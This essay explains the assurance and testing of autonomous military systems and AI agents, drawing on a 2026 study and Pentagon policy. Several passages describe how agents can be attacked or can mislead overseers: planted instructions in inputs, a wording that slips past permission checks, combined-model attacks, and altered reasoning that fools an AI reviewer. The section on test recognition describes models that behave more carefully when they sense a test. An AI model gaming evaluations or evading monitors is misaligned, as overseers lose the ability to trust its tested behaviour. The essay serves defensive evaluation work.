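Suppose the missile-hunting aircraft flies 3,000 trials in spring without breaking a limit. This result supports an upper bound of about 1 violation in 1,000 missions. In November, a commander wants to send the aircraft to another region, with snow on the roads and different makes of lorry. The bound comes from the spring trials, so the commander needs a reason to believe it also holds for the November missions.

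### The assurance case

An assurance case puts that reason in writing. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for the claim, and an argument linking the two. For the aircraft, it might run as follows:

- **Claim:** in the approved region this winter, the aircraft will break its limits on fewer than 1 mission in 1,000.
- **Evidence:** it completed 3,000 trials in spring without a violation.
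- **Argument:** the winter missions will resemble the trials in everything that affects whether the aircraft breaks its limits.

The claim could be false even if the evidence is flawless, because the argument is about missions that nobody has flown yet. The argument depends on four similarities.

| What has to match | How it could fail for the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The system | Engineers update the recognition software in October |
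| The conditions | Snow changes how vehicles look from the air |
| The cases in the sample | The region has a model of lorry that no trial included |
| The measure | The trials counted attacks on the wrong vehicles but not people hidden near the right ones |

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

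Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that this linking argument is the weak part of the case for software agents. A developer can state a clear claim, run careful tests and satisfy every procedure, and still learn little about how the agent will behave in service.

### Eight assumptions behind 240 testing practices

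Richard and colleagues studied how much confidence testing could justify in agents that help military staffs direct their forces. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced one such system, Agent Network, and promised to test it rigorously. Agent Network will scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options.

The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document specified what testers should examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then examined what each practice assumed about the system under test and arrived at eight assumptions.

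| What testers assume | Why a software agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can stand for many | The agent makes up its own sequence of steps, and similar requests can lead to very different sequences |
| Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses during the job which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and helper agents can join after approval |
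| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow, and memory can link one trial to another |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour without any new version |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent divides its goal into smaller ones and reorders them |
| Parts behave in the same way once combined | Agents pass each other free text that did not exist when testers checked the parts |
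| A person can supervise | The agent may act too fast, or in too many places, for anyone to follow |

The missile-hunting aircraft meets more of these assumptions than the repair agent. Its sensors and weapons are fixed before take-off, and its designers can erase its memory after each mission. The repair agent reads whatever the logs contain and may carry notes from one repair to the next. Removing those notes would make the agent easier to test, but it would have to diagnose every recurring fault from the beginning.

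### Two reassignments that look alike

The first assumption causes trouble in an example about an agent that recommends where military units should go. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the screening unit, which guards the main force's approaches, an hour before the main force goes into action. The second move would leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

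Testers cannot try every input, so they normally sort inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test one or a few from each class. Both proposals are unit reassignments, so a tester might put them in one class and test only the maintenance unit's reassignment. If 10 of 1,000 possible reassignments would expose the main force, a tester who tried one at random would miss the danger 99% of the time.

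The danger comes from how a move combines with the timing of the battle, so a complete list of units and data sources would not solve the problem. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers need to know which moves the agent has authority to make. In terms of the admissible set, the two actions are of the same type but the situation, s, differs. A commander could require approval for any move that leaves the main force without a screen, and testers could then check that rule in many situations.

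### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues find that published practices do not support broad claims such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature.

A claim based on test results covers a bounded mission, meaning one role in stated conditions, much as a driverless taxi's permit covers certain streets and hours. Bounding a mission is harder in war because an enemy can change the conditions and has good reason to.

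A test that checks only whether an agent restored the ordering service would miss that it read customer records it had no need to see along the way. Testers can have a second AI model review the whole record of a run, but the reviewer can be misled. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the rate of wrong positive verdicts by up to 90%. They recommend using such reviewers to find cases that deserve attention, not to certify a system. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Claude Code's auto mode does, should at least prevent it from being misled in this way.

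Testers can use existing rule languages for agents to check that a permission system blocks a specified class of action. The results support claims about the rule and its enforcement, but not about whether the agent's other choices are wise.

Testers can give the agent the same task many times, with the same software, tools and starting memory, and record how much the runs differ. Without that baseline, they can't tell whether an odd result next month comes from a change in the agent or from its ordinary variation. This variation can hide the effect testers are looking for. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal difference between runs.

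Richard and colleagues openly state the study's limits. They used public sources, so they may have missed solutions to some of these problems already found by secret programmes or by engineers whose methods never reach official documents. They ran no experiments, and mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and what the testing methods require. Many of the remedies come from other industries or from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. They also left human supervision of agents largely for later research. The study gives good reason to doubt broad claims based on standard tests, but it does not show that any particular agent in service is unsafe.

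### Adversaries who change the inputs

The statistical bound assumes that the conditions in the trials and the missions come from the same source, but an adversary chooses conditions deliberately. Suppose that one wording in 10,000, typed into an order form, gets a forbidden command past the repair agent's permission system. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen wordings would miss it about 74% of the time. An attacker who found it could use it in every order, raising the rate of violations from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%.

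Ordinary input checks give little protection against planted instructions. Software can confirm that a customer's name is text of a permitted length, but an instruction to the agent can pass the same check. Because the agent chooses what to read, testers also cannot list in advance every place an attacker might leave instructions.

Attackers can exploit combinations of systems too. In a 2024 experiment that Richard and colleagues describe, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two AI models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. Testing each model separately would have made the pair look far safer than it was.

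Testers can respond by hiring people to attack the complete system and giving them time to learn from their failures, as a real enemy would. The result still depends on how skilled those people are. Unlike a count of random trials, it does not yield a bound on the failure rate, because a better attacker could succeed where they failed.

### Systems that change after approval

An update is the easiest change to notice because somebody installs it, but an agent's memory can also change its behavior, and that is harder to notice. Suppose the repair agent once cleared old exports from a folder on the full disk and saved a note that files there are safe to delete. Three months later, the company starts keeping the only copy of its tax records in that folder. The agent has the same model, tools and permissions as when it was approved, but the note makes it more likely to propose deleting the records.

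Richard and colleagues give a military example, in which an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. When one officer replaces another, the agent passes on sensor observations together with its own earlier inferences, without marking which is which. The new officer may mistake an inference for an observation. Current practice does not require a new test, because nobody has installed new software. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the test results valid, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that is supposed to remember.

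Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Richard and colleagues cite researchers who in 2026 compared agents with and without accumulated memory and traced differences in behaviour to what the agents had stored. To do the same with a system in use, engineers need a record of where each memory came from, and few systems keep one.

New tools can matter as much as new memories. If an engineer connects the repair agent to the payments server, the agent can immediately damage more things, even if its model and instructions stay the same.

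### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell test scenarios from real work, and some behave more carefully when a scenario looks like a test. If the repair agent did this, 3,000 clean trials would show how it behaves in tests but could be weak evidence of how it behaves on a live server. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, for example by replaying records of real faults, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue. A permission system is less exposed to this problem because it applies the same rule to a command even if the agent behaves differently outside tests.

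### What the Pentagon requires after a change

For weapons, the Department of Defense directive on autonomy deals with change by requiring repeated approval and testing. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the armed forces field it. A version that differs substantially from the approved one needs both approvals again.

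If engineers adapted the aircraft for mountains instead of desert, the new environment could require a new review even if the recognition software stayed the same. But the clause refers to modified versions and variants, so it is less clear that an unmodified aircraft would need a new approval if the enemy began to disguise launchers as lorries.

The directive's testing rules cover that case better. The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Before fielding, the senior officials must also confirm that someone is watching for changes in data inputs and use. After any change to the system, testers must check that critical safety features still work and must identify any new operating states, such as a mode in which the aircraft waits beside a road. Each new state may need its own tests, and a change in how the aircraft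 moves between states may require testers to repeat operational tests on the whole system.

These duties have gaps. Some weapons, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised defences for bases and crewed ships, need no senior approval, although the testing rules still apply to them. The deputy secretary can waive senior approval for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover testing. The directive does not mention memory that a system builds up in service. It requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon to correct unintended behaviour. That is sensible, but each quick correction produces a version that has been tested less than the one it replaces.

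Staff agents like those in the study are not weapons, so the directive does not cover them. A newer instruction on software may fill part of the gap. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction took effect on 8 September and requires the department's organisations to monitor the performance of AI systems continuously while they are in use. Software teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Such records would help an investigator identify which update preceded a fault.

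### The Pentagon's test office

Much of the retesting that the directive calls for happens only when the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation orders it. Congress created this office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, the defense secretary ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields where they lacked expertise. They also said that weapons were now more likely to have undocumented shortcomings when they reached troops. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

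A letter by two Democratic members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives more of the audit's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. That leaves nearly six programmes per civilian post, up from about two. The letter is political and urges the Pentagon to reverse the cuts, but these figures come from the auditors. The Pentagon had estimated that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year.

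The office also had only 15 of about 110 "middle tier" programmes, which use a faster route for buying weapons, on its oversight list in February 2026. Staff worried that the armed forces might use that route to avoid some tests. The auditors suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026, it had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter, though POGO, a group that monitors the US government, has archived copies. An assurance case is hard to challenge if nobody outside the Pentagon can read the evidence for it.

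The office's guidance on AI is also incomplete. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples such as pictures of launchers. Some of its rules are demanding, such as the requirement that testers keep an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes unfamiliar and potentially faulty inputs. But as issued in December 2024, it excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The office promises to add them when testing procedures mature. The manual therefore suits the aircraft's image recognition much better than it suits an agent built on a language model. A separate office, responsible for testing during development, has issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation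 of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

### Approval that expires

An approval can have an end date in case an important change goes unnoticed. If such a change is equally likely to happen on any day, a system with a 90-day approval would run on outdated evidence for an average of 45 days before the next test, compared with 15 days for a 30-day approval.

Renewing the approval is difficult because repeating the 3,000 flights would take 2,000 flying hours each time. A shorter test of 300 flights would support a bound of only about 1%, ten times looser than the original. Testers could run most of the renewal in simulation and fly only where conditions have changed, but the renewed approval would then depend heavily on the simulator.

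An approval should also lapse early after events such as a new tool, a new region or a violation. Richard and colleagues add that someone must be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A named officer or engineer should have to stop the system when its approval lapses, because the expiry has no effect if the system keeps running.

Frequent small updates need a different arrangement. American regulators let medical device makers get a stated range of changes approved in advance, along with the tests for each. The same approach could work for the aircraft if each update were compared with the originally approved version, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed.

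### Staged release

An armed force can also install a new version on a few aircraft before the rest. Suppose an update causes a violation on 1 mission in 100, and each of 100 aircraft flies once a day. If all 100 receive the update, it will cause about one violation a day. If investigators need ten days to connect the first violation with the update, it will cause about ten more in that time. If only five aircraft have the update, the expected number in those ten days is 0.5.

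The benefit comes almost entirely from that delay. If the force recognised the first violation at once and grounded every aircraft, both methods would lead to about one violation. Staged release is therefore most useful for errors that take time to discover, such as a strike on a misidentified lorry that nobody inspects for a week.

Deploying the system in stages is less useful against an enemy who waits. A few aircraft in a quiet area may meet no decoys or jamming, and the enemy may not begin to adapt until the whole fleet is in use. The early stages should include some hard conditions, such as decoys and jamming, with a person approving each attack.

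### Logging near-violations

Violations are rare in a good system, so detecting a change by counting them takes a long time. Near-violations are more common and can give an earlier warning. Suppose a delivery drone that approaches its geofence stops an average of 10 m inside the line, with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the distances follow a bell curve, the drone will cross the line about once in 3.5 million approaches. After the operator fits heavier batteries, the average falls to 6 m, and the rate rises to about 1 in 740.

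Ten approaches would be enough to reveal the shorter distance, because the average of ten would normally vary by only about 0.6 m. The chance of seeing a violation in those ten is just over 1%. The exact rates assume that distances follow a bell curve, which may not describe extreme cases well, but the fall in the average is a warning even if they don't.

Operators should also log every time a monitor steps in. A rising number would suggest that the software needs correcting more often, even if the monitor has caught every mistake so far.

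Some errors don't appear in the log as near-violations. If the aircraft's software wrongly identifies a lorry as a launcher with 99% confidence, the log records a value well above the 90% needed to attack. A single-use weapon also destroys its log unless it transmits the data first.

### Monitoring in service

Monitoring can catch undeclared changes in behaviour, but it has to compare current behaviour with a fixed reference. Suppose an alarm sounds when the repair agent deletes at least 20% more files than in the previous month. If deletions grow by 15% a month, after a year the agent will be deleting more than five times as many files without having set off the alarm. Richard and colleagues warn that self-updating baselines have this problem, and suggest pairing them with a fixed reference.

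One such reference is a frozen copy of the agent, with the software and memory it had at approval. Engineers periodically give the copy a sample of the working agent's tasks and compare how the two respond. If the working agent now proposes to delete files that the copy would leave alone, its memory is a likely cause. The copy must run where it cannot affect the live server, and engineers need to run each task several times to tell a real difference from ordinary variation.

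A difference between the two does not show which is right, since the working agent may have learned that a folder is safe to clear. In service, unlike on a test range, somebody has to find out afterwards whether the decision was right. An engineer can check a sample of the agent's deletions against the backups every week. After a strike by the aircraft, it may be impossible to reach the wreckage, and the strike video may contain no more information than the software had when it chose the target.
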